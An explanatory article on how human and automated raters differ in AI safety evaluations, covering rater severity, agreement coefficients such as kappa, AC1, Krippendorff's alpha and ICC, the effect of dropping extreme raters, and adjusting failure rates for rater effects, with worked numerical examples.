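# Rater reliability in AI safety evaluations, and when extreme raters may be excluded

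## What raters do, and how their judgments differ

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves dangerously or would help someone who wants to do harm. Evaluators give the system a set of prompts or tasks, collect its responses and count the bad ones. Sometimes a program can do the counting by checking, for example, whether code runs or whether a multiple-choice answer matches the key. Most safety questions have no such key and require judgment, such as whether a reply puts a suicidal user at risk or whether a page of chemistry would be of any use to a poisoner. The person or language model that makes the judgment is called a rater, or a "grader" in some sources. Raters of the same responses differ, sometimes a great deal, so any result partly reflects the raters rather than the system.

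The result is usually a failure rate, the share of a system's responses that raters judge unsafe or otherwise failing. Developers publish this rate, or the share of responses that pass, when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model, gives a "harmless response rate" for single requests. This rate was slightly lower than the previous model's, mainly on requests about illegal substances. OpenAI claims in its 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from people who deliberately try to provoke it. Both comparisons depend on a person or an automated system judging each response.

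### Where raters come in

In the simplest of these jobs, labelling, a rater reads a prompt and the system's response, then marks the response safe or unsafe, or rates how harmful it is. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 participants rated responses on a five-point harmfulness scale. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tracked harm across eight model releases on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful".

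Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Raters judge whether each attack worked, which can be hard because a system may partly comply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of how researchers score such attacks, used a five-level scale. Level 1 is an open refusal, and level 2 is a reply that seems to engage but steers away. At level 3 the system gives some of what the attacker wanted, with caveats or gaps, and at level 5 it complies without reservation. Levels 3 and above counted as harmful. The human labellers judged intent and compliance, not technical accuracy, so malicious code that would never run could still count as a successful attack.

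Other evaluations measure what a system knows, and their raters score work against a rubric, a written guide to what earns which mark. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) describes how the British government's AI Security Institute asks models open-ended questions and scores answers of 100 to 400 words as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Some raters grade much longer work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises an Anthropic trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric of the key steps.

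Some raters are human annotators without special knowledge of the subject, often from crowdsourcing platforms or data-labelling firms. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, compare them with the people who score school and university examinations. Testing companies keep very large pools of trained, long-serving raters, so one odd rater hardly affects the results. In AI work, the pools may be smaller and the raters less well trained and less motivated, and a few odd raters can affect the results. Other raters are domain experts, such as psychiatrists or biologists, who are scarcer and cost more. The AI Security Institute typically uses people with doctorates in the relevant field.

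Automated graders are language models that evaluators use as raters, with a prompt that contains the question, the guidance and the answer. They can score every answer, which would cost too much with experts. The institute checks its automated grader against experts on a smaller sample, typically 50 answers when a new system arrives. These checks matter because a grader that does well on one kind of text may do poorly on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four automated graders on the output of red-team attacks and found that, on average, they matched the human labels only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard, though, because it included only responses that another automated grader had already marked as harmful, which excluded most of the flat refusals that are easy to grade.

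### Four sources of difference

Two raters may disagree about a response because one is stricter. Severity is a rater's stable tendency to judge more strictly or more leniently than other raters of the same items. It can be large even among people using the same rubric. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, and found that two reviewers of the same batches of recordings differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall score. That difference was larger than the agent's improvement, which the reviewers were there to measure and which was 0.53 standard deviations over five months after adjusting for who was scoring.

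The pattern in that commercial quality programme also appears in safety work. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored chatbots' behaviour day by day as a user's delusions grew. On the main outcome, one rater averaged 2.47, while the other three averaged between 2.09 and 2.21 and agreed closely with one another. The study used the median of the four scores, which one consistently high or low rater barely changes.

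Automated graders also differ in severity, but their severity may depend on the scoring protocol. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) compared four language models as raters under two protocols. The models' average scores ranged from 71.5 to 84.4 under one protocol and from 38.7 to 51.2 under the other. Gemma-4 was the most generous of the four under the first protocol and the strictest under the second.

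Raters can also be randomly inconsistent. The same rater may judge the same response differently on different days because the case is borderline or their attention slipped, and a language model's verdict can also vary each time it samples an answer. These errors have no consistent direction, so they average out as ratings accumulate, whereas a strict rater remains just as strict after ten times as many ratings. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen reduce random error by having the automated grader mark the same answer several times and taking the most common grade. Five repeats were often enough to improve the grading, but better wording of the grader's prompt helped more, which suggests that random error was not the main problem.

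A rubric's wording matters because raters can interpret it differently. For *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two researchers coded how confident a language model sounded, as "hedged", "qualified" or "assertive". Their agreement was middling at first, at 0.498 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After re-reading the definitions and scoring confidence again, they agreed on all 359 responses. One likely source of the early disagreement is that a plain statement with no qualifier counted as "qualified", which is not how most people would understand the word. The perfect second score means that both researchers had come to apply the definitions in the same way, but it is not evidence that the definitions were good.

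In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), a human coder and two language models judged the same 28 examples and said yes to 26, 18 and 15 of them, respectively. An audit then found that the rules for each case were written in an expert's shorthand. Plain-language explanations stayed in the models' context throughout, but the human coder had seen them only on an opening screen. At that stage, nobody could tell whether the human coder was lenient or had not fully understood the instructions.

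Finally, a rater may know something that the others don't. An expert who recognises that a harmless-looking step completes a dangerous procedure will flag a response that everyone else passes. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, an automated grader scored the "psychological grounding" of replies higher than two human annotators did, by 0.56 and 0.94 points on average. *PsychoSafe* hypothesises that the humans drew on psychological theory in general, while the grader used only what the user's message contained, but the grader may equally have just been more lenient. Some evaluators exclude outside knowledge on purpose. For example, the AI Security Institute's sample prompt tells the automated grader to treat the marking guidance as exhaustive. This makes marks consistent, but it also means that a correct and dangerous answer is marked wrong if the guidance doesn't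 cover it.

These sources are hard to separate in data. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated the same 360 chatbot responses on eight factors, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scale. Their overall averages were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64 out of 5, which looks like an ordinary difference in severity. But on one factor, whether the reply was clear about the limits of what an AI can offer, the strictest psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. The most lenient, Rater A, gave a 4 to 170 responses on this factor, and Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of those.

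Interviews explained the gap. Rater C gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was content if the reply was not presented as therapy and pointed towards professional help. The two had read the criterion differently, and Rater C's reason was that a chatbot cannot detect how isolated its user is or whom else that user could turn to. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was principled and not error. Three raters is a small sample, and people can find principles for their habits after the fact. Still, carelessness does not explain a pattern that holds in 96% of cases, and the averages alone would not have shown its source.

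### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement is how often raters give the same judgment on the same item. (Coefficients exist that correct it for chance.) Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated:

reliability = variance due to real differences ÷ total variance of the ratings

Pooling all their factors, Jafari and colleagues put this share at about 27%. The other 73% was disagreement between the psychiatrists and measurement error.

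Raters can agree closely even when reliability coefficients are low. In the study of delusions, raters agreed most about four chatbots that hardly changed over the whole period. Yet the reliability coefficients for those four were zero or below, because there was almost no real variation for the ratings to detect. The same can happen with a very safe system, which has hardly any failures to find.

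Ratings are valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which makes it reliable but wrong. Similarly, ten raters following the intent-and-compliance rule from *A Coin Flip for Safety* could all flag every response that contains malicious code, pass all the others, and give identical ratings a week later. If half of that code would never run, and the evaluator reports the share of responses flagged as the share of attacks that gave the attacker a working weapon, the reported figure is far too high. Comparing the raters with each other would not reveal the error. For the same reason, when nine raters agree and one differs, their agreement does not show that the nine are right.

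### Extreme ratings, extreme raters and extreme performers

"Outlier" can refer to three different things in an evaluation, and deleting each has a different effect.

An extreme rating is a single judgment far from the other judgments of the same item. Deleting it leaves the rater's other ratings in place. Evaluators sometimes drop single ratings for reasons unrelated to how extreme they are. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* excluded participants' ratings of responses to their own prompts, to avoid self-assessment bias, but kept their ratings of responses to other participants' prompts.

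An extreme rater is a person or model whose ratings as a whole lie far from those of the other raters. Excluding an extreme rater removes all of their ratings, including those the other raters agree with. Sometimes researchers exclude a rater only as a check. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) recalculated the AI system's lead four times, leaving out a different one of the four raters each time. The lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 points, compared with 1.35 with all four included, and the headline result kept all four raters.

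"Extreme" is easily confused with "extremity", which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use for a style of marking at the ends of the scale, such as giving all 1s and 7s. A rater can be extreme without this style. Rater C, for example, gave 332 scores of 2 and almost no other scores.

An extreme performer is a person, hospital or AI system whose measured result lies far from the rest; it is the subject of the evaluation, not a rater. If a panel rates five models and one fails three times as often as the others, that model's failure rate is the finding. Deleting the model would make the group look safer and defeat the purpose of the evaluation. The same arithmetic identifies outlying hospitals and outlying raters, so it is easy to apply a rule about one to the other without asking what the deletion removes.

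### Ten raters and 100 responses

Differences between raters can affect whether a system is released. In a hypothetical evaluation, ten raters each judge the same 100 responses from one system as safe or unsafe. Nine of them flag 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 responses as unsafe, and the tenth flags 20. Six of those 20 are also flagged by most of the other raters, and the remaining 14 by no one else. The developer's limit for release is a 7% failure rate.

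| Raters included | Unsafe flags | Judgments | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 74 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Without the tenth | 54 | 900 | 6.0% |

Including the tenth rater moves the system from under the limit to over it. The whole difference between the two averages comes from the 14 responses that only the tenth rater flagged. If the tenth rater had passed those responses, the average across all ten raters would also be 6.0%.

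Several explanations would produce the same ten totals. The tenth rater may be severe and have failed 14 borderline responses that the others let through. The rater may have been tired, and might fail a different 14 on a second reading. The rater may have interpreted a clause in the rubric more broadly than the others did. Or the 14 responses may contain something dangerous that only this rater had the training to recognise, in which case the true failure rate is about 20% and both averages are far too low.

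## Measuring agreement between raters

The ten totals in that example show how many responses each rater flagged, but not how often two raters flagged the same response. Measuring that requires comparing their ratings item by item, and an agreement coefficient summarizes the comparison in a single number. The choice of coefficient depends on how many raters there are, whether they give labels or scores, and whether every rater judged every item. The same ratings can produce a value of 0.29 with one coefficient and 0.91 with another.

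| Coefficient | Ratings it suits | How it allows for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Labels, any number of raters | Not at all |
| Cohen's kappa | Labels, two raters | Random labelling at each rater's own rate |
| Fleiss' kappa | Labels, several raters | Random labelling at one rate for all raters |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels, ordered scales or scores, with or without gaps | Random pairing of all the ratings |
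| Gwet's AC1 | Labels, two or more raters | Coin flips on some of the items |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Numerical scores, two or more raters | Compares variances instead |

### Two raters and rare failures

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 responses as safe or unsafe. Each flags six, but only two of those are the same responses.

| | Rater 2: unsafe | Rater 2: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
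| Rater 1: unsafe | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Rater 1: safe | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of items to which both raters give the same label, here (2 + 90) ÷ 100, or 92%. Two raters who paid no attention could come close to this figure. If each flagged 6% of responses at random, they would both flag a response 0.36% of the time (0.06 × 0.06) and both pass it 88.36% of the time (0.94 × 0.94), so they would agree on about 88.7% of responses by chance.

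Cohen's kappa corrects for this luck. With p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

The calculation of p_e assumes that each rater labels at random but keeps their own flagging rate, which gives the 88.7% above. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest reading kappa in terms of disagreements, which is often easier. The two raters disagreed on 8% of responses, and random labelling would have made them disagree on 11.3%. Their disagreement was therefore about 71% of what chance would produce, and kappa is the remaining 29%.

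Kappa depends heavily on how common failures are. If the raters had both flagged the same 46 responses, both passed another 46 and again disagreed on eight, agreement would still be 92% but kappa would be 0.84. Random labelling produces much less agreement when half the responses are unsafe, so 92% is further above chance. Some statisticians consider kappa's low value for rare outcomes a defect and call it the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a different coefficient, AC1, whenever one of two outcomes makes up more than 60% of cases, which would be true of almost any evaluation of a reasonably safe system.

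In a handbook chapter from AgreeStat, the statistician K. L. Gwet presents his AC1 as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different p_e. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about most items and flip a fair coin on the rest, so that chance agreement arises only on the coin-flip items, and on half of those. Nobody can observe which items these are. Gwet therefore estimates their share from the average flagging rate π, as 4π(1 − π), which is largest when raters flag half of all items. Halving it gives:

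p_e = 2π(1 − π)

With π at 0.06, p_e is 0.113, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) ÷ (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91.

In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke (2023) object that 2π(1 − π) is also the probability that two independent raters with the same flagging rate disagree. In the example, the same 11.3% is chance disagreement in kappa and chance agreement in AC1. For a fixed percent agreement, AC1 therefore rises as failures get rarer, while kappa falls. AC1 can be high even when the raters' judgments are unrelated. If the two raters had each flagged 6% of responses at random, AC1 would be about 0.87. If they had each flagged six responses with none in common, it would still be 0.86.

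The main argument for AC1 is that it stays close to percent agreement. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, applied both coefficients to diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of patients. Kappa ranged from 0.565 to 1, and AC1 from 0.757 to 1. But because AC1 follows percent agreement so closely, it has the same main weakness, which is that agreement on easy passes dominates the score when failures are rare.

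A safety evaluator mostly wants to know something else: if one rater flags a response, how likely is the other to flag it too? Positive agreement answers this. It is twice the number of responses that both raters flagged, divided by the sum of their totals:

positive agreement = (2 × 2) ÷ (6 + 6) = 0.33

The corresponding figure for passes, negative agreement, is 180 ÷ 188, or 0.96. Percent agreement is a weighted average of the two figures, and here passes get 94% of the weight. A stricter measure, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of responses both raters flagged by the number at least one rater flagged, giving 2 ÷ 10, or 0.20.

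Positive agreement is not corrected for chance, but two raters who each flagged 6% of responses at random would score only 0.06 on average, so these two raters, at 0.33, do share some idea of what is unsafe. Rescaling 0.33 the way kappa rescales percent agreement gives (0.33 − 0.06) ÷ (1 − 0.06) = 0.29, the same value as kappa. The two are equal for any two-by-two table. The low kappa here therefore reflects real disagreement about which responses were unsafe.

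The disagreement would not show in the headline result, because both raters report a failure rate of 6%. An evaluator who counts a response as failing only if both raters flag it would report 2%, and one who counts it if either rater flags it would report 10%. Under the 7% release limit from the earlier example, the system would pass by the first rule and fail by the second. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend reporting several coefficients, along with the share of items that each rater flagged. When failures are rare, the coefficients should include positive agreement.

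### Several raters, missing ratings and ordered scales

With more than two raters, "agreement" could mean that everyone agrees or that a majority does. Most coefficients instead average over all pairs of raters. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, set out the calculation for Fleiss' kappa. If x of R raters flag an item, the share of rater pairs that agree on it is:

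[x(x − 1) + (R − x)(R − x − 1)] ÷ [R(R − 1)]

When one rater in ten flags a response and the other nine pass it, 36 of the 45 pairs of raters agree, so agreement on that response is 0.80. Averaging over all responses gives p_o. For p_e, Fleiss used a single flagging rate, p, calculated from all the ratings, which makes chance agreement p² + (1 − p)². Both values then go into the same formula as Cohen's kappa.

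Using a single flagging rate for all raters assumes that they are equally severe. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa therefore extends an older coefficient, Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Vanbelle and colleagues advise using Fleiss' kappa when different raters judge different items, but prefer a version that keeps each rater's own flagging rate, often called Conger's kappa, when the same raters judge every item. The two values are usually close, but if a report gives only "kappa", readers can't tell which one it used.

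Large evaluations often have gaps, because no rater has time to judge every response. Krippendorff's alpha can handle them, since it uses whichever pairs of ratings exist for each item. For this reason, Stanford AIMS Lab describes it as the default for messy data from many annotators. The core of alpha is:

α = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected from pairing ratings at random, regardless of item. For unordered labels with no missing ratings, alpha is nearly the same as Fleiss' kappa. In the two-rater example, alpha is also 0.29, so it responds to rare failures in the same way.

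Alpha can also take account of how far apart two ratings are. Plain kappa treats a 1 against a 2 on a five-point harm scale as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. With squared distances, the smaller gap counts as 1 and the larger as 16. (Weighted kappa does the same for two raters.)

However, distances can mislead when a scale has a cut-off. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted levels 3 and above as harmful. Squared distances would give a disagreement between 2 and 3 the same small weight as one between 4 and 5, although only the first changes whether the response counts as a successful attack. An evaluator who publishes a failure rate based on a cut-off should also calculate agreement on the resulting harmful-or-not labels.

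### Numerical scores from one rater or a panel

For numerical scores, the usual coefficient is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is a form of reliability. Write V_items for the variance due to real differences between the things rated, V_raters for the variance due to differences in severity, and V_rest for everything else. Then:

ICC(2,1) = V_items ÷ (V_items + V_raters + V_rest)

ICC(2,k) = V_items ÷ [V_items + (V_raters + V_rest) ÷ k]

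ICC(2,1) is the reliability of one rater's scores, and ICC(2,k) is the reliability of the average of k raters' scores. The "2" refers to a model in which every rater scores every item and the raters are a random sample from a larger pool. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* contrasts this with ICC(3,1), which applies when the raters in the study are the only ones of interest.

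Different versions of the ICC can give different values for the same scores. Suppose one rater gives four responses harm scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. V_items is 1.67, V_raters is 0.5 and V_rest is zero, so ICC(2,1) is 0.77, and ICC(2,k) for the average of the two raters is 0.87. But ICC(3,1) is 1. The table of versions in *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ICC(3,1) as a measure of consistency, which ignores a constant gap between raters. If scores of 4 and above count as harmful, these two raters report failure rates of 25% and 50%. Consistency is enough to rank systems scored by the same raters, but measuring agreement on failure rates requires a version that measures absolute agreement, such as ICC(2,1).

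One rater's reliability can be turned into a panel's with the Spearman–Brown formula:

ICC(2,k) = k × ICC(2,1) ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ICC(2,1)]

If a single rater's reliability is 0.30, the average of three such raters has a reliability of 0.56 and the average of ten has 0.81, even though each rater is no more reliable than before. An evaluator who publishes the average of three raters' scores can therefore report 0.56. If three raters all score a trial batch but then split the remaining responses between them, each of the remaining scores comes from one person, and the relevant figure is 0.30. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, which had three evaluators score 132 chatbot answers to dental patients, reports reliability for both a single rater and the average, so readers can see how much of the reliability comes from averaging.

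### Confidence intervals and labels

A coefficient calculated from 100 responses only estimates how well the raters would agree on similar responses. When failures are rare, it can depend on very few responses. If the two raters in the example had shared three flags instead of two, while still flagging six each, kappa would have been 0.47 instead of 0.29. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the original kappa runs from −0.07 to 0.65, so it includes anything from no agreement beyond chance to fairly good agreement. For positive agreement, the interval runs from about zero to 0.68.

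Narrower intervals need more items or more raters. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate that, when 35% of cases are abnormal, estimating a percent agreement of about 80% to within five points would take 144 cases with three raters or 95 with eight. They also warn that several statistical packages calculate the standard error as if the true kappa were zero, which tends to make the interval too narrow. The interval can also be estimated with a bootstrap, as in the study of dental answers, which resampled responses with replacement, keeping each response's three scores together, and recalculated the ICC 5,000 times to see how much it varied.

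Many papers report agreement as a word such as "moderate" or "substantial" instead of a number. These words come from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the bands as "poor" for values of zero or less, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" from 0.21 to 0.40, "moderate" from 0.41 to 0.60, "substantial" from 0.61 to 0.80, and "almost perfect" for anything higher. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline.

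Other conventions differ from theirs. Jafari and colleagues use Cicchetti's guidelines for the ICC, under which 0.60 to 0.74 is "good", and Krippendorff's rule that data with an alpha below 0.67 are not a sound basis for conclusions. So a value of 0.65 could be "substantial", "good" or unusable, depending on which coefficient it is and which convention the author chose.

Vanbelle and colleagues advise against such labels, partly because the agreement needed depends on the stakes. In their example, 0.70 may be fine for measuring the heart rates of recreational runners but is probably too low in medicine. Labels also leave out the confidence interval, and researchers often apply the Landis and Koch scale to coefficients it wasn't made for. On that scale, the agreement in the two-rater example would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Vach and Gerke argue against applying the scale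 to AC1 at all.

### What a pooled figure can hide

Safety evaluations usually cover several kinds of harm, and raters may agree well on mild harms but poorly on severe ones. If two raters agree on all 95 routine responses in a set of 100 but disagree on three of the five that concern suicide, their overall agreement is still 97%.

Knights, Conlan and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread in *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance*, where two people graded 118 test conversations with a chatbot for the website of Westminster City Council in London. Krippendorff's alpha was at least 0.97 for toxicity, relevance, refusals and the safety of users' messages, and 0.72 for fluency. It was about 0.65 for conciseness and for "agent safety", which was whether the chatbot's own messages contained risky, harmful or toxic content. The average of the seven figures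 would be about 0.84, well above Krippendorff's threshold, but the item most directly about the chatbot's safety falls just below it. That low figure may partly reflect how few messages there were to flag, an explanation readers can consider only because Knights and colleagues reported the indicators separately.

Pooling factors can also produce a higher coefficient than most of them have individually. The psychiatrists' pooled ICC(2,1) was 0.269, higher than the coefficients for six of their eight factors, including the severity of potential harm (0.186) and its likelihood (0.161).

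### Removing the rater who disagrees

When agreement is low, the quickest way to raise it is to drop the rater who differs most. Vanbelle and colleagues show this with a hypothetical example from a 1991 article in *The Lancet*. Five experienced obstetricians each classify the same 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate during labour as normal or abnormal. Obstetricians A to D each call between six and nine recordings abnormal, and E calls 12 abnormal. The table gives the coefficients with and without E, and their 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

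| Coefficient | All five | Without E |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |
| Kappa, each rater's own rate | 0.45 (0.22–0.67) | 0.75 (0.52–0.97) |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.44 (0.20–0.67) | 0.74 (0.52–0.97) |
| Positive agreement | 0.66 (0.47–0.86) | 0.83 (0.67–0.99) |
| Negative agreement | 0.78 (0.68–0.87) | 0.91 (0.82–1.00) |

Every coefficient rises, and kappa goes from "moderate" to "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. But the other four obstetricians' 80 classifications have not changed, so any errors in them remain.

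Removing E necessarily raises percent agreement. The overall 73% is the average of all ten pairs of raters. The four pairs that include E agree on 50% of recordings on average, and the other six agree on 88%, so removing E's pairs raises the average. In any panel of three or more, removing the rater with the lowest average agreement has the same effect unless all the raters are tied, even if they labelled the items at random. The kappas follow less directly from this arithmetic, but they generally rise too, as they do here, when the removed rater differs greatly from the others.

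A rise in agreement after an exclusion is therefore no evidence that the exclusion was right. Obstetrician E may have misread normal recordings, or may have noticed signs of distress that the other four missed, and the table would be the same either way. Dropping the tenth rater from the earlier panel would raise agreement on the 14 disputed responses from 0.80 to 1, even if all 14 are dangerous.

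## Separating a rater's severity from the system's performance

An evaluator can estimate how strict a rater is and adjust the result for it instead of removing the rater. This keeps the rater's judgments, including what they show about which responses are worse than others. But it works only if the evaluator plans for it when assigning responses to raters.

### Why raters must overlap

Suppose rater A judges 100 responses from one system and fails 5, while rater B judges 100 responses from another system and fails 10. The second system may be twice as unsafe, or rater B may be twice as strict. No statistical method can separate these explanations from these ratings alone, because each rater judged only one system. If both raters had also judged a few dozen of the same responses, the difference between their failure rates on those responses would show roughly how much stricter B is.

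An evaluator can compare the severity of raters A and C, even if they share no responses, as long as each shares some with rater B. But if A and B share responses only with each other, and C and D only with each other, the evaluator can't tell from the ratings which pair is stricter, however many responses each pair judges.

Zhang and Esposito found a large gap between two reviewers in a study of a job-interview agent whose reviewers changed partway through. The study covers 2,611 recorded interviews, in 14 batches from March to August 2026. Reviewers scored each recording on nine aspects of the call, such as delays and sound quality, and the study averages these scores into an index. They also noted any "critical failure", such as a dropped session. Reviewer A worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and took about half of each later batch. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings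 in a single batch.

The model behind their analysis is simple:

score = agent's performance in that batch + reviewer's effect + noise

The average score for a batch therefore includes the average effect of whoever scored it. Reviewer B was the stricter of the two on the index, so B's arrival pulled the average down just as the agent was improving. Between 9 May and 10 August, the raw average rose by 0.13 standard deviations, but it rose by 0.48 with the reviewers' effects removed. Over the whole period, the raw scores showed practically no trend (0.002 standard deviations a month), while the adjusted scores rose by 0.102 a month. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.124 a month, so the adjustment did not create the improvement.

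A recording's batch explained 1.4% of the variance in the index, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. The batch captures only how the agent changed from one fortnight to the next, so we can't conclude from these figures that reviewers matter ten times as much as the agent. Most of the variation was between individual interviews, and neither the batch nor the reviewer explains it.

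For critical failures, which are more like the failures in a safety evaluation, adding the reviewer raised the explained variance only from 1.6% to 2.1%. Explained variance is usually small when the outcome is a rare yes or no, so this small increase doesn't show that reviewers hardly mattered. Within the same batches, the share of recordings flagged for critical failures was 2.2 percentage points lower for reviewer B than for reviewer A. The smoothed failure rate, on reviewer A's scale, never rose above 6.3%, so replacing A with B could have cut the measured rate by a third or more.

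Reviewer B was stricter than A on the index and more lenient on critical failures. The gap varied across the nine aspects, from 1.40 standard deviations on delays to 0.13 on the structure of the conversation, and the two reviewers agreed on whether the video froze. Zhang and Esposito found that reviewers differed most on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and least on whether something had happened. A single correction for B's strictness would have increased the error in the critical-failure rate. A safety evaluator whose rubric covers several kinds of harm should estimate each rater's severity separately for each kind.

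They advise giving part of every batch to two raters, having at least one rater work on all the batches, and estimating the raters' effects before reporting any trend. If two raters share batches but not individual recordings, the method also assumes that neither gets the harder recordings. Having both raters judge the same responses removes the need for that assumption.

The method also assumes that a rater's severity stays the same. In the nine batches that A and B shared, the gap between their scores on the index ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, more variation than chance would produce. The gap is steady enough to follow a trend over several months, but not to correct a single batch precisely. If both raters had grown more lenient at the same rate, the agent would have seemed to improve, and the scores would not have revealed the mistake.

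### How much raters add to the uncertainty

Published failure rates often come with a margin of error that reflects only the number of responses. A different set of raters would also have produced a different rate. When every rater judges every response, the variance of a system's average score has three parts:

variance of the average = V_items ÷ n + V_raters ÷ k + V_rest ÷ (n × k)

Here n is the number of responses, k is the number of raters, and the three variances are those in the ICC formula. The square root of the result is the standard error, which is roughly how far the average would typically move if the evaluator repeated the evaluation with new responses and new raters.

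For example, variances of 0.04 for items, 0.004 for raters and 0.03 for everything else would suit a system that fails about 8% of the time and raters whose individual rates of marking failures typically differ from the average by about six percentage points.

| Responses | Raters | Judgments | Part from items | Part from raters | Part from the rest | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
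| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.00040 | 0.00133 | 0.00010 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 0.00004 | 0.00133 | 0.00001 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.00040 | 0.00040 | 0.00003 | 0.029 |

With three raters, increasing the number of responses from 100 to 1,000 reduces the standard error only from 4.3 to 3.7 percentage points. Even an unlimited number of responses would leave it at almost 3.7, because more responses don't reduce the part of the error that comes from the raters. Using ten raters and 100 responses reduces the standard error to 2.9 points, with a third as many judgments as three raters and 1,000 responses.

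An evaluator who can collect 3,000 judgments could do better still by dividing the 1,000 responses among ten groups of three raters, with 100 responses per group. This uses 30 raters instead of three and lowers the standard error to 1.4 points. But the groups have no responses in common, so nobody can tell a strict group from one that received worse responses. Having every group also rate a small shared set of responses would fix this with few extra judgments.

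Treating the 3,000 judgments from three raters on 1,000 responses as independent would give a standard error of the square root of 0.074 ÷ 3,000, or 0.5 percentage points, when it is really 3.7. A developer could then report a failure rate of "8%, plus or minus 1%" when three other raters might easily have produced 4% or 12%.

A panel can have a high reliability coefficient and tell worse responses from better ones, but still be too strict or too lenient overall. With the same variances, ICC(2,k) for the average of three raters is 0.78, whether there are 100 responses or 1,000.

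Rater severity matters less when comparing systems. If the same three raters judge two systems, a rater who adds six points to both failure rates doesn't change the difference between them. In practice, severity cancels only partly, because one system has more borderline responses for a strict rater to fail. Even so, it is better to have the same people rate an old model and its replacement than to compare new ratings with last year's published figure.

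An evaluator also has to estimate V_raters, and three raters give a very poor estimate of how much raters in general differ. They could run a trial with 10 or 15 raters on a small set of responses and use the resulting estimate to plan the main evaluation.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring who gave each rating. One of their datasets was DICES, in which 123 raters (104 in another version that analysts use) each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers simulated two AI models, one matching the human ratings as closely as a fresh draw of raters would, and the other with 30% of its responses changed at random. They then checked how easily a significance test could detect that the first was better.

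In one version of the simulation, the same raters scored every conversation, so a strict rater affected all of them. In the other, each conversation had new raters, which let strict and lenient raters average out more than they would in a real evaluation. With 5,000 ratings, 40 per conversation, and majority-style voting to settle each label, the p-value was 0.045 with the same raters and 0.019 with new ones. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the two models were equally good.) When only 20% of the second model's responses were changed, 25,000 ratings were enough for a significant result with new raters for each conversation, but even 50,000 were not enough with the same raters throughout.

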